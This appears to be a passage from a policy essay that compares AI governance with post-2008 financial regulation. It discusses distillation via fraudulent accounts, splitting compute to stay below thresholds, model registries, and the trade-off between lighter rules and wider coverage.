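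In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) opposes restrictions on open models but agrees that companies selling access to models are often best placed to stop abuse. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a single one might have looked ordinary, and only a company that can compare accounts is likely to notice the pattern. Stout adds that the government's main trade tool, a list of foreign firms to which Americans can't freely export, doesn't stop anyone in the United States from downloading a published model.

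A bank that lends to a fund has its own reason to check the fund's loans, because it may not be repaid. A cloud company lacks that incentive because it gets its fee even if a customer uses an AI model to attack a hospital. A law would have to create the incentive with fines or liability. EU and British rules already cover technology companies that banks depend on, but they are mainly meant to keep financial services running, not to make suppliers monitor their customers.

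Developers could also divide their work among suppliers. If each cloud company had to report any customer that used more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer could split a run of 10²⁶ operations among 12 companies and stay below the threshold at each, though this would be slow and awkward. Limits on a bank's lending to a single fund have a similar weakness, because the fund can borrow from several banks. A regulator would need to combine the suppliers' reports.

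*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a regulatory perimeter that adjusts as the technology changes and covers both frontier projects and their main computing providers. Developers would have less reason to stay just below a fixed threshold. But according to the paper, strict rules could push AI development underground or into countries that don't adopt them.

### Monitoring what the rules don't cover

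Paech (2026) argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that regulators have to arrange in advance to see what is happening. Paech writes that about $60 trillion of shadow banking was almost entirely out of regulators' sight before 2008, but this overstates how little they knew. US regulators had written a capital rule for conduits in 2004 and had regulated money market funds for decades. They had much less information about how these firms' losses would spread. Better data would have helped, but regulators also had to be willing to act on what they already knew.

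The Financial Stability Board now surveys nonbanks every year and sorts them by what they do. Hadfield's proposed registry for frontier models would instead have developers tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested a model and what risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

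A registry can therefore stop a model's commercial use, whereas the Board's survey can't stop a fund from doing business. But the survey can count nonbanks that never asked for a licence, while a registry shows only the models that developers have registered. Hadfield leaves open whether a company must check the registration of an open-weight model it downloads and runs internally. That question matters for leakage because Airbnb uses Chinese models on servers in the United States. A yearly survey of large companies could show how common such use is, even if the law didn't require them to register anything.

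Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents that sign contracts or make purchases, so that anyone they harm can find a person or company to sue. A close precedent is the standard identity code for firms that trade in financial markets, which authorities created after they struggled to work out who owed what to whom when Lehman Brothers failed. An identity code works well for agents whose owners want to do business legally, but criminals won't register their agents.

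### Lighter rules or wider coverage?

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants to ease some bank rules partly because they have pushed business to nonbanks. The AI equivalent would be easing the rules on leading developers so that customers have less reason to leave them. Stout argues similarly from the history of export controls that limits on chips encouraged Chinese companies to develop substitutes, and that limits on open models would protect a few American firms from competition. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also warns that overly strict British rules could deny people in Britain useful technology without making the world much safer.

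The argument has some force because a few dangerous users could cancel out a rule's benefits by switching to open models. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse regulated models, and 10% succeed. A new rule cuts the success rate to 5%, but attempts that move to open models succeed 60% of the time. If 50 attempts move, successful attacks fall from 100 to about 78. If 150 move, they rise to about 133. With these invented numbers, the rule does more harm than good once about 91 attempts (9%) move.

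But loosening the safeguards wouldn't reverse the damage. When a loan returns to a bank, the bank's equity can absorb losses on it. An attacker who returns to a leading model because its safeguards are weaker is no less dangerous and has a better tool. Bowman's reasoning therefore applies better to paperwork and delays than to safeguards. Regulators could also let leading developers give verified security testers fuller access, which would give defenders less reason to switch.

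Others draw the opposite lesson from finance. Paech wants rules to depend on what a firm does rather than its legal form, and wants countries to give market access only to firms that comply. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives a general argument that supports wider coverage: firms respond to rules by moving work to other organisations or countries, or by passing risk to their users, so harm can fall where regulators are looking and reappear elsewhere.

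Wider coverage needs more money and more agreement than rules for a few large developers do. Paech points out that financial regulators could at least agree on stability as a goal after 2008, while governments disagree about what they want from AI. Even with that common goal, most countries had not adopted the Financial Stability Board's minimum haircuts a decade after the Board agreed on them.
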